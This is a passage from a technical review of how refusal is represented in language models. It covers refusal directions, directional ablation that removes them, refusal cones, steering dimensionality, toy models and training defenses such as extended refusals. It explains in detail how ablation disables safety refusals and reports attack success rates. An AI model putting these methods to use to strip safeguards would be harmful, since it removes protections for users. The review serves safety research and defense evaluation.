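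Directions from a single category transferred poorly. On a pool of prompts from all eleven sets, each one removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, and most removed less than 4%. A failed ablation can result from a poor estimate of the direction, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has another refusal mechanism. The researchers built two directions from WildGuardMix, choosing the prompts by different rules. One removed 96% of Gemma's refusals on safety and content-policy prompts, and the other removed 2.5%.

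This also affects the paper's result for a direction built from a mixture of all eleven sets. According to the main text, this direction removed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. In the appendix, those figures are for directions built from other selections of prompts, one of which came from WildGuardMix alone. The simple mixtures removed 46%, 38% and 35% on average, and the results for Qwen varied widely with the prompts drawn. There seems to be a substantial shared component, but the main text's figures overstate how reliably a mixture captures it.

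### A shared core of features

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to break activations into simpler features and explain how different directions can have similar effects. For each of eleven sets of prompts, the researchers ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. They kept the top 1,000 of 16,384. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. The rest appeared in only some lists, and several of these matched particular topics or styles of refusal, such as requests for unsupported media or threats of harassment.

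In a simplified version of their account, the safety direction is 0.8 of a core refusal feature plus 0.6 of a safety feature, and the ability direction is 0.8 of the same core feature plus 0.6 of an ability feature. If the three features are orthogonal, the cosine between the two directions is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they are clearly distinct. Adding either direction raises the core feature by the same amount, which makes the model refuse, while the second feature influences the reason the model gives. Removing the safety direction reduces the core feature but leaves the ability feature in place, which could explain why some non-safety refusals survive.

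Two tests support this account. Steering with the average of just ten refusal features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had much weaker effects. When the researchers rebuilt the original directions from the top-ranked features, the results had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

The size of the core is less certain. Ten of the eleven sets share a pool of harmless prompts, which makes their lists more alike, and a list of 1,000 features probably includes many with little connection to refusal. The labels may also be unreliable, because a language model wrote them from examples and described the same feature as a response to missing input in one dataset and to malware requests in another.

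Uneven refusal across languages is not good evidence that each language has its own refusal direction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful prompts into 17 languages and tested three models. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of prompts in widely used languages and more than 70% in those with less training data. In many of these failures, the activations still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction estimated from English. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but these prompts fail to trigger it.

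### Why a cone does not protect refusal

Defenders of the single-direction view can accept most of these findings. Removing any single direction in a cone tends to disable refusal, so a larger cone gives an attacker more options without giving the model a backup. In the earlier sum example, the cone has two dimensions, but its steering dimensionality (the smallest subspace dimension that reliably induces and suppresses a behavior) is one, and removing any direction in the cone makes the model comply.

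*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats reliance on any single refusal mechanism as a point of failure that training should remove. On this view, safety depends on functional redundancy, meaning that the model still refuses after losing one of the directions that carry refusal. A refusal cone doesn't show redundancy, because a direction belongs to the cone only if removing it alone stops the model from refusing.

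Refusal may be somewhat redundant in some newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reran the cone optimization on Qwen models and removed one, three or five directions at once. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing one direction gave an attack success rate of 67%, and removing five gave 72%. In Qwen 3 8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the rates were only 23% and 34%, and removing the difference-in-means direction gave just 7%.

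With Winninger's own method of finding directions, removing five directions instead of one raised the rate for Qwen 3 8B from 20% to 73%. For Qwen 3 14B, removing five directions produced a rate of only 19%. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on either model, so general damage is unlikely to explain the increases.

These results suggest that removing a single direction is not enough to disable refusal in some models, but they don't establish that the other directions also represent refusal. When Winninger added the directions to Qwen 3 8B one at a time, the first induced refusals. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and the rest had little or no effect. Winninger is unsure whether this is due to the model or a mistake in the implementation, and cautions that the scores depend on how the judge models are prompted. The two generations of Qwen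 also differ in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing them can't show whether a training method made refusal harder to remove.

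## What it means for refusal to have more than one dimension

Winninger's results for Qwen 3 could mean that refusal in those models has more than one dimension, or only that its main direction is harder to find. The answer depends on what "dimension" measures. Researchers use the word, or something close to it, for four quantities:

- spread: how many directions the differences between harmful and harmless activations extend along
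- cone dimension: how many orthogonal directions a refusal cone has
- steering dimensionality: the size of the smallest subspace that reliably induces and suppresses refusal
- functional redundancy: whether refusal survives the loss of one of the directions that carry it

A training method can raise one of these and leave the others where they were.

### Three models on two axes

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that every harmless prompt gives (0, 0). Three imaginary models differ in where they put harmful prompts and in their rule for refusing.

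Case A is a version of the sum example used earlier for refusal cones. Every harmful prompt gives (3, 3), and the model refuses if the two numbers add up to more than 4. If r = (a, b) has length one and neither entry is negative, the sum after removing r is:

6 − 3(a + b)²

Since (a + b)² is at least 1, the sum is at most 3, and the model complies. Adding 5r to a harmless prompt gives a sum of at least 5, and the model refuses. The whole quadrant is therefore a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though removing any one direction in it stops the model from refusing.

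Case B has the same activations, but the model refuses if either number is above 1.5. Removing the first axis leaves (0, 3) and removing the second leaves (3, 0). The model still refuses in both cases, so each axis is a backup for the other. But the difference in means is the diagonal (3, 3), and removing it eliminates both signals. Removing a direction ends refusal only if that direction is within 22.5 degrees of the diagonal. No two such directions are at right angles, so the cone has just one dimension.

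Case C uses the same rule as Case B, but half of the harmful prompts give (4, 0) and the other half give (0, 4). The difference in means is (2, 2). Removing that direction turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and (0, 4) into (−2, 2). Each pair still has a number above 1.5, so the model still refuses every harmful prompt. Removing any other single direction also fails to end refusal for both halves, but removing both axes does end it.

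| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cone dimension | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering dimensionality | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses after losing one axis | No | Yes | Half of prompts |
| Refuses after losing the difference in means | No | No | Yes |

The model with the largest cone is the easiest to disable. Case C resists removal of the difference in means, but each prompt's refusal depends on only one direction. The model answers a request at (4, 0) once the first axis is removed, so someone who can choose a different direction for each prompt needs to remove only one at a time.

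### How far the activations spread

Stable rank summarizes the singular values of a matrix in one number:

stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A matrix with rows (3, 4) and (8, −6) has singular values of 10 and 5, so its stable rank is (10² + 5²)/10² = 1.25. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) applies this measure to a matrix in which each row is one harmful prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, seven sets of 60 harmful prompts gave stable ranks of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60.

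If the stable rank is close to 1, one direction accounts for most of the difference between harmful and harmless activations, so removing it should leave little of that difference for the model to act on. If the stable rank is higher, more should remain. Consistent with this, Labunets found that removing the difference in means increased harmful answers less when the stable rank was higher. One of these comparisons used the same model with different harmful prompts. Stable rank therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and a comparison between two training methods has to use the same prompts for both. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, which is what disables the model in Case C.

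Other studies report explained variance, the share of the summed squared singular values that each component accounts for. Stable rank is one divided by the largest component's share. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) subtracted harmless activations from harmful ones for 100 pairs of prompts. In the standard Llama-2 7B chat model, the first component explained 49% of the variance and the second only 5%. A share of 49% corresponds to a stable rank of about 2, but with one direction removed, the model refused only 20% of 520 harmful requests. Much of the remaining variance probably reflects differences in topic and wording between the prompts in each pair.

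Dimension can also be measured by effective rank, the number of components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applies this measure to the vectors of classifiers trained to detect harmful content. With a cutoff of 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer but the second-to-last. When the researchers orthogonalized the activations before training the classifiers, no layer had a rank of 1 at that cutoff, but every layer did at 84%. So whether harmfulness counts as one-dimensional can depend on the cutoff. The classifiers also detect harmfulness rather than refusal, and a model's refusals need not depend on everything a classifier can detect in its activations.

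Spread can overstate or understate the number of dimensions refusal has, as adding a third number to the toy activations shows. If the third number in Case A records the topic, and is 4 for half of the harmful prompts and −4 for the rest, the stable rank rises from 1 to 34/18, or about 1.9, although removing the difference in means still ends refusal. If the third number in Case C is 10 for every harmful prompt because the harmful collection has a different writing style, the stable rank drops from 2 to 116/108, or about 1.07. The difference in means is then (2, 2, 10), and removing it leaves (2, −2, 0) or (−2, 2, 0), so the model still refuses every harmful prompt.

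Models may also have backup refusal features that don't show up in the spread. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for sparse autoencoder features whose removal made two models answer harmful prompts. They found 110 such features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B, but 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers stopped removing these inactive features, successful jailbreaks fell from roughly 600 to 372 out of 861 prompts in Llama, and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma.

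Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing some features causes inactive ones to activate and take over. A feature that is inactive in the unmodified model adds nothing to the spread of that model's activations, so it does not affect the stable rank. A model could therefore have a stable rank of 1 and keep refusing after losing its main refusal direction.

### How many directions it takes to control refusal

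Steering dimensionality avoids some of these problems because it depends on what the model does after an intervention. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, introduced the measure. They call a behavior t-dimensional if control over it improves as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off. If S(k) is the success rate with a k-dimensional subspace, the two conditions are:

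S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k is less than t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k is t or more

Both conditions must hold when adding directions, which should induce the behavior, and when removing the subspace, which should suppress it. A reply counts as a success only if it changes as intended and is coherent.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. They built each subspace from 200 differences between activations, using one of three methods. K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and averages each cluster, so with one cluster it gives the ordinary difference in means. The other two are singular value decomposition and principal component analysis, which differ here only because principal component analysis subtracts the average difference first.

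They studied two kinds of refusal. For safety refusal, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues did. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they told the model to refuse a set of harmless questions in some runs and answer them in others, then compared activations at the end of the refusals and the answers.

They tested removal on 50 prompts in each of four settings:

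- harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models. Adding it induced refusals almost as reliably as adding combinations of several directions. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to refuse anything harmful. In the original study, however, Llama-2 models with a safety-minded system prompt still refused most requests after the direction was removed, so the effect of such instructions seems to vary between models.

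K-means, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis all found subspaces that worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis did not find one in Llama. This may be because it subtracts the average difference before looking for directions. In Case A every difference is (3, 3), so subtracting the average removes the direction that matters and leaves nothing to analyze.

Refusal on instruction was harder to control. In Llama, adding directions found by K-means stopped helping beyond three dimensions, and removing even five was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, removing directions changed refusal behavior but also made many replies incoherent. The subspace for safety refusal did little to stop either model from refusing when told to refuse everything. This is consistent with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found that models still refuse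 many incomplete or impossible requests after a safety direction is removed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. Their evidence is stronger for safety refusal, which a single direction was enough to control. Five directions failed to control instructed refusal, but five better ones might succeed. The researchers estimated the directions from the ends of finished replies, where the activations may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. They also removed the directions only in the middle third of the layers, and because the instruction stays in the prompt, later layers could use it again.

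Adding directions reveals little about dimension. The researchers choose one set of coefficients on validation prompts, then add the same combination of directions to every test prompt. A fixed combination of five vectors is itself a single vector, so a larger subspace gives the search more vectors to choose from, but the intervention is still a shift along one direction. Refusal in Case C takes two dimensions to suppress but only one to induce, since adding (2, 2) to a harmless prompt triggers it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes steering toward refusal as a "one-dimensional control knob" because any of eleven directions has much the same effect. Case C would meet that criterion too, so evidence about dimension has to come mainly from removing directions.

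The sample is also small, at 50 prompts. If a model's repeated replies to the same prompt tend to agree, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a second direction that raised that rate by a few points could go unnoticed.

### Why this is compatible with refusal cones

A steering dimensionality of one is compatible with the five-dimensional cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found through optimization. Cone dimension describes how many different directions can each control refusal alone, while steering dimensionality describes how many are needed at once. Wollschläger and colleagues removed the sampled directions one at a time, so a high success rate in their test is evidence that one is enough. Wang and colleagues also see no conflict, since their methods produced distinct directions with comparable effects.

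A similar distinction applies to a claim of redundancy in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026). The researchers used two methods to select the most relevant 1% of a model's components, and editing either selection installed refusal. The selections overlapped by only 3% to 6% across four models (shared members divided by all members of both), compared with 0.5% for a random selection. The researchers infer that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace." But this redundancy is in the ways of switching refusal on. It doesn't follow that a model with refusal installed would keep refusing if it lost one of the components involved, since Case A has many ways to induce refusal but no backup.

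Other results are harder to explain if refusal has only one dimension. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more representationally independent directions together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, adding directions should not keep improving control if refusal is one-dimensional. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that choosing the best of several sampled directions for each prompt worked better as the cone grew, up to four dimensions. Choosing among directions would not help in Case A, where every direction in the cone works on every prompt, but it would in Case C.

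The steering study included neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 3, so the findings may simply reflect differences between models. Most plausibly, one direction accounts for nearly all safety refusal in many ordinary chat models, and additional directions contribute less in some models.

### Tests for a training method

A claim that training has raised the dimension of refusal, in a sense that matters for ablation, should meet four conditions:

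1. The model keeps refusing harmful requests after losing a re-estimated direction, one computed afresh from the trained model.
2. It also keeps refusing after losing several such directions together.
3. Its replies after the removal are coherent.
4. Without any intervention, it still answers harmless requests and keeps its general abilities.

Case B shows why researchers need to re-estimate the refusal direction after training. Suppose harmful prompts gave (3, 0) before training, so the refusal direction was the first axis. Training then adds the second signal and moves these prompts to (3, 3). If researchers remove the old direction, the trained model keeps refusing and seems robust. But if they recompute the difference in means, they get the diagonal, and removing it ends refusal.

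Abbas and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in Llama-2 7B after latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations while teaching it to behave safely. The trained model withstood directions taken from other versions of Llama-2 better than those versions did. But when the researchers removed the direction re-estimated from the trained model itself, it refused only 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the standard chat model. The difference is too small to show that the training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

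Passing the re-estimation test once is not conclusive, because the estimate may be poor. For many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that most candidate difference-in-means vectors had side effects too large for a successful attack. Their optimized search could find usable directions with small side effects. Researchers should therefore test a trained model with directions from at least two methods, since training may have made the direction harder for one method to find without making the model less dependent on it.

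*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* makes the case for removing several directions together. It acknowledges that ordinary models have several refusal features but calls any redundancy they provide "not functional." The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B over ten rounds, finding a new refusal direction in each round. They trained one version to refuse with every direction found so far removed, and the other with only the latest removed.

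The two versions responded similarly when the researchers added directions, but very differently when they removed them cumulatively. In each version, five of the ten directions lowered compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added alone. With all ten removed, the attack success rate was 1% for the version trained without any of the earlier directions and 97% for the other. Counting the directions that can induce refusal would have missed almost all of this difference.

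However, the 1% figure only partly meets the second condition, because the ten directions came from successive stages of training and the model had been trained to refuse without them. A direction computed from the finished model is a harder test. Removing the same number of random directions, as Winninger did, is also a useful control, because removing more of the activation is more likely to cause general damage.

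Prakash and colleagues found that removing just ten refusal-related features from each layer made Llama-3.1-8B produce degenerate text, partly, they said, because early layers handle grammar. Comparisons of training methods therefore need to check that the output is coherent. Otherwise, depending on the scorer, broken text can count as a successful removal of refusal or as successful safety training. Training could also tie refusal so closely to general abilities that removing it would ruin them. That might deter an attacker, but refusal could still depend on a single direction.

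Over-refusal matters because a model that refuses every request would survive any ablation. The version of Llama-3-8B that withstood the removal of ten directions still answered 92% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 98% before the training. The comparison used 50 prompts, so the drop amounts to three additional refusals. The model's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 61.2% to 61.0%.

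## How the wording of training refusals shapes the direction

Chat models tend to refuse in much the same words whatever the request. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) show Llama-2-7B-chat answering questions about Wi-Fi networks, shoplifting and cryptocurrency wallets with the same opening, "I cannot provide." ("Abliteration" is a common name for building directional ablation into a model's weights.) Labunets argues that this repetition helps explain why refusal lies along so few directions, because when many training refusals share an opening, they push the model's activations in nearly the same direction.

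### The gradient for the first token

At the end of a prompt, the model has a vector h at its last layer, which it turns into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token k has a stored vector w_k, and its score is the dot product of w_k and h, plus a constant that doesn't matter here. The model then converts the scores into probabilities p. If the refusal in the training data begins with token r, the loss for that token is:

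loss = −ln p(r) = −(score of r) + ln(sum of e^score over all tokens)

Raising the score of token k slightly changes the second term by p(k) times the increase. It changes the first term only if k is r. So the derivative with respect to the scores is p − e, where e is a vector with a 1 for token r and a 0 for every other token. Since each score depends on h through w_k, the gradient with respect to h is:

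g = W(p − e) = Wp − w_r

Here W is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and Wp is their average, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h toward the vector of the refusal's first token and away from the vectors of the tokens the model would otherwise have produced.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sure", "I" and "That", with vectors (−2, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). On one harmful prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the probability-weighted average of the vectors, Wp, is (−1.6, 0). If the training refusal begins with "I", the push on the activation is (2, 2) − (−1.6, 0) = (3.6, 2). On another prompt whose refusal also begins with "I", the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the push is (3.2, 2). The cosine similarity between the two pushes is above 0.99, even if the prompts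 have nothing else in common.

If the refusal for the second prompt begins with "That" instead, that example's push becomes (3.2, −2), and the cosine drops to 0.48. The cosine stays above zero because both examples still push the activation away from "Sure".

Labunets computes the loss only for the first token of each refusal. That token may matter so much because later tokens are easier to predict. Once a reply has begun with "I'm sorry, but I", even a model without safety training can predict roughly what follows. When the model already gives the correct token a probability near 1, p is almost equal to e in the same formula, so the gradient is close to zero.

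In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues use this effect to explain why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They measured how well the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each token of a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the correct token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5. Their proof assumes a value near 1, so later tokens probably contribute a weaker training signal but not a negligible one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes shallow safety training to gradients that fade after the early tokens.

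### How much variety the openings have

Labunets stacks the target vectors e for N refusals as the rows of a matrix and proves that its stable rank, the measure of spread defined earlier, depends only on the most common opening:

stable rank = N / (number of refusals with the most common first token)

This is 1 divided by that token's frequency. In the proof, two rows are identical if their refusals begin with the same token and orthogonal if they don't. Each opening token therefore has its own direction, whose squared singular value is the number of refusals that begin with that token. These squares add up to N.

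If 80 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If they divide evenly among eight openings, each opening has ten refusals, and the stable rank is 80/10 = 8. But if 73 begin with "I" and the other seven each have a unique opening, the stable rank is 80/73, or about 1.1. Adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform dataset therefore barely raises the stable rank.

Varying the wording of refusals adds less variety to the gradients than to the targets. In the three-token example, changing one refusal from "I" to "That" raises the stable rank of the targets from 1 to 2, but raises that of the gradients only from 1.00 to 1.34, because both gradients still push the model away from "Sure".

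Labunets found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. The experiment kept the model's weights fixed and used 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with a reply beginning with "I". Labunets paired each prompt with a target refusal from a pool of 1 to 16 short phrases, all with different first tokens. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the gradients rose in the middle and later layers. It soon leveled off at the last layer because the model's predictions stayed the same. In a middle layer, where the refusal direction has its strongest effect, the stable rank was about 2.3 times its value at the last layer.

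Labunets also proves that if a single invertible linear map carried every prompt's gradient from one layer to the layer before, stable rank could grow or shrink by at most the square of the map's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor). A condition number of 2 would allow a factor of 4 per layer, or more than 65,000 over eight layers. This is too loose to be useful for 80 prompts, whose stable rank can't exceed 80. The theorem's assumption also fails in a real transformer, where the map varies from prompt to prompt. The evidence that variety carries back to the middle layers therefore comes from the measured ratio.

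### Whether these updates produce the refusal direction

Training changes a model's weights, so the gradient with respect to an activation is only an estimate of how that activation will move. To measure the actual movement, Labunets took one very small training step on a single prompt, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the weights. Labunets repeated this for seven sets of 60 prompts and three kinds of target: the model's own refusals, the answers it gave after ablation, and random English words.

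Steps toward refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average, and steps toward either of the other targets moved them the opposite way. In the middle layer, the main axis of movement had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, far above chance. The stable rank of the movements was close to that of the differences between harmful and harmless activations.

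The match is weaker beyond the average direction. When Labunets subtracted the averages and compared the remaining directions, the overlap in the middle layer depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal. These measurements also come from the finished chat model, so they show what a little more refusal training would do to it. The idea that the original training worked the same way is an inference.

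### When the direction appears during training

The Allen Institute has released OLMo 2 1B at several stages of training. Labunets estimated a refusal direction at each stage from 60 harmful prompts and measured how much removing it lowered the refusal rate. After pre-training alone, the model rarely refused, and removing the direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused nearly all of the prompts, and removing the direction lowered the refusal rate. The reduction was larger after preference optimization and remained larger in the checkpoints that followed reinforcement learning.

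The direction changed little from supervised fine-tuning onward. The estimates at each stage were closely aligned with the final one, and their stable ranks were similar. The preference and reinforcement stages therefore showed no sign of spreading refusal over more directions, and removing one direction worked better after them. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in their data and number of updates as well as their objectives, so this comparison can't identify the cause. The controlled comparison of training methods by Nguyen and colleagues is better suited to identifying it.

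Pre-training may supply a direction that refusal training then connects more strongly to refusing. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), adding a direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to a version with supervised fine-tuning made that version refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than the same direction produced in the base model. The removal result for the base model doesn't rule this out, because a model that hardly refuses has few refusals to lose. Labunets also leaves open the possibility that the base model has refusal mechanisms that a difference in means doesn't find.

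### Do varied openings make ablation less effective?

In one of two experiments on this question, Labunets kept the model's weights fixed and varied the prompts. The experiment used nine sets of 80 prompts that the model refuses, drawn from WildJailbreak, a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with written refusals. The number of different opening tokens in a set's written refusals ranged from 1 to 16. Sets with more different opening tokens had a higher stable rank, which was associated with a smaller increase in harmful answers after ablation. The refusal rate also fell less, but this trend was slight.

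This is weak evidence about training, because the model was the same throughout. Its own refusals of these prompts also opened in much less varied ways than the written ones. The sets with more varied written refusals may also contain more varied requests, which would themselves raise the stable rank.

In the other experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to refuse 40 chemistry questions that the model would normally answer. The training refusals for each copy had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, in roughly equal shares. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets estimated a new refusal direction for each from its first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions.

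When the training refusals used more openings, the stable rank was higher and removing the direction lowered the refusal rate less. The largest drop measured during training was 55 percentage points with eight openings (22 of 40 questions) and 37.5 points with 16 (15 of 40). The effect of removing the direction peaked early and then shrank as training continued, so the gap depends on when it is measured.

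The fine-tuning result is promising because only the refusals differed between the copies. But it comes from one small model and 40 English questions, and the model had already been through safety training, so the new refusals may have partly reused its existing refusal direction. Labunets also estimated each direction on the same questions used to test it, which makes ablation as effective as possible on those questions but doesn't show whether the direction would work on others.

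Labunets removed only one direction at a time, which is a more basic limitation. If refusals with different openings push different questions along different directions, the trained model may resemble Case C from the earlier toy examples, which still refuses after the difference in means is removed but not after both its directions are removed. Labunets concludes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defense.

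### Fixed openings and over-refusal

Separate evidence suggests that a fixed opening affects what a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models with seven to nine billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. They kept the prompts the same and changed the structure of the refusals, which normally consisted of a stock statement followed by a rationale. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B fully answered harmless XSTest prompts after this training.

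| Refusals in the training data | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed statement, then rationale | 39 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58 |
| Statement at the end | 60 |
| Rationale only | 71 |

All six versions answered only 2% to 3% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench. Compared with using the rationale alone, adding "Thank you for asking!" as a fixed opening accounted for most of the increase in over-refusal, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. So the repetition seems to matter, and not only the meaning of the repeated words.

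Another test suggests how this happens. Kim and Kim added a refusal statement only to the training examples that contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot," the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while results for most other words changed little. The model seems to have learned to associate the statement with the word.

Kim and Kim's results are consistent with Labunets's account, in which a repeated opening gives many different examples the same training signal. But Kim and Kim measured behavior and token probabilities, not refusal directions, and did not test ablation. Their results give developers a reason to vary or move the refusal statement, whether or not that adds refusal directions.

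### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the whole refusal, giving it three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical rationale. For a question about forging email addresses for phishing, the reply explains what email spoofing is, declines to provide techniques, and describes the harm that phishing causes. They used GPT-4o to write such refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with normal answers, for a total of 10,000 training examples.

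They fine-tuned three chat models on this data and computed new candidate directions from each. They removed each direction in turn and reported the one that lowered refusal the most while leaving more than 70% of replies coherent. "Ordinary" in the table means the released chat model without this fine-tuning, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusal before ablation | Refusal after | Coherence after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
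|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

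These differences are large, and an outdated direction can't explain them because the directions come from the trained models themselves. After ablation, the Llama model with extended refusals lost 4.6 points on MMLU and the smaller Qwen model lost 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for their ordinary versions. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with general abilities. But the three-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 0.5 points and still kept a high refusal score, so this entanglement doesn't seem necessary for refusal to survive ablation.

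The experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same harmful prompts with short refusals. The models with extended refusals were trained on thousands more safety examples than the ordinary ones, which could account for part of the difference. In a survey of such evaluations, Brugere and colleagues list this one as having a single ablation attack, no competing defenses and no variation in random seeds. The researchers also did not test whether the models had become more likely to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

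### What the refusal score counts

The refusal scores come from a judge model that classified replies to 550 harmful questions as safe or unsafe, but a safe reply isn't always a refusal. After ablation, a model might write the harmless overview it learned to start its replies with and then stop, or move on to general remarks about the topic. The judge would probably classify both replies as safe, so they would be counted as refusals.

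Incoherent replies may also count as safe, but too few replies were incoherent to explain the result. In the Llama model with extended refusals, 10.9% of replies were incoherent after ablation. Even if the judge counted all of these as safe, 81.8% of replies were both coherent and safe, about four times the ordinary model's score.

Abu Shairah and colleagues repeated the scoring with Llama Guard and got similar figures of 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3% for the three models, in the order of the table. This makes it less likely that the first scores reflect a quirk of one judge. But both judges classify safety, so neither set of scores measures how many replies were refusals. A useless overview may prevent harm as well as a refusal does, but the difference matters here because the experiment is supposed to show that refusal itself survives the loss of a direction.

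### More directions, or a later decision?

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions. Their main geometric evidence comes from the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations at the end of the network. Ablation reduced this distance by 26% to 38% in the ordinary models but by only 10% to 18% in the models with extended refusals.

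This distance doesn't measure how many directions separate the two averages, and it doesn't reliably track refusal. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the ordinary Llama model, which scored 21% on refusal, and 61 in the version with extended refusals, which scored 93%.

Another possible explanation is that the training moved the decision to refuse to a later point in the reply. An ordinary refusal begins immediately, so the activations at the end of the prompt must already favor refusing. An extended refusal begins like an encyclopedia entry, and the model doesn't have to decline until several sentences later. A direction estimated at the end of the prompt might then mostly reflect the choice to write an overview. Removing it could disrupt the overview, which would fit the loss of coherence, without affecting a refusal that depends on a different direction later on. Brugere and colleagues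 similarly describe the method as dispersing refusal across token positions, and point out that the evaluation still used the same kind of estimate.

The gradient formula suggests that a later refusal could be just as concentrated in one direction. The model gives "I'm sorry" a low probability after a neutral overview, so the gradient there is large. If most extended refusals switch from explaining to declining with the same few words, their gradients at that point will be nearly parallel, much as they are at the start of an ordinary refusal. Refusal would then still depend on one main direction, but at a position where the researchers did not look for it.

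Extended refusals might also work for the reason Labunets gives. An overview tends to begin with the name of its topic, so the first tokens vary from prompt to prompt, which should raise the stable rank at the end of the prompt. These effects could all occur together, and distinguishing them would require estimating directions at the point where the reply turns to refusal and removing several directions at once. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report doing either.

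## Imitation, preference and reasoning-based training compared

Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods on closely matched data. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B each in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the data for reasoning-augmented fine-tuning.

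Like other preference methods, ORPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. If P is the model's average per-token probability for a reply, the odds of that reply are P / (1 − P). With R as the preferred reply's odds divided by the rejected reply's odds, the loss is:

loss = −ln P(preferred) − 0.1 × ln(R / (1 + R))

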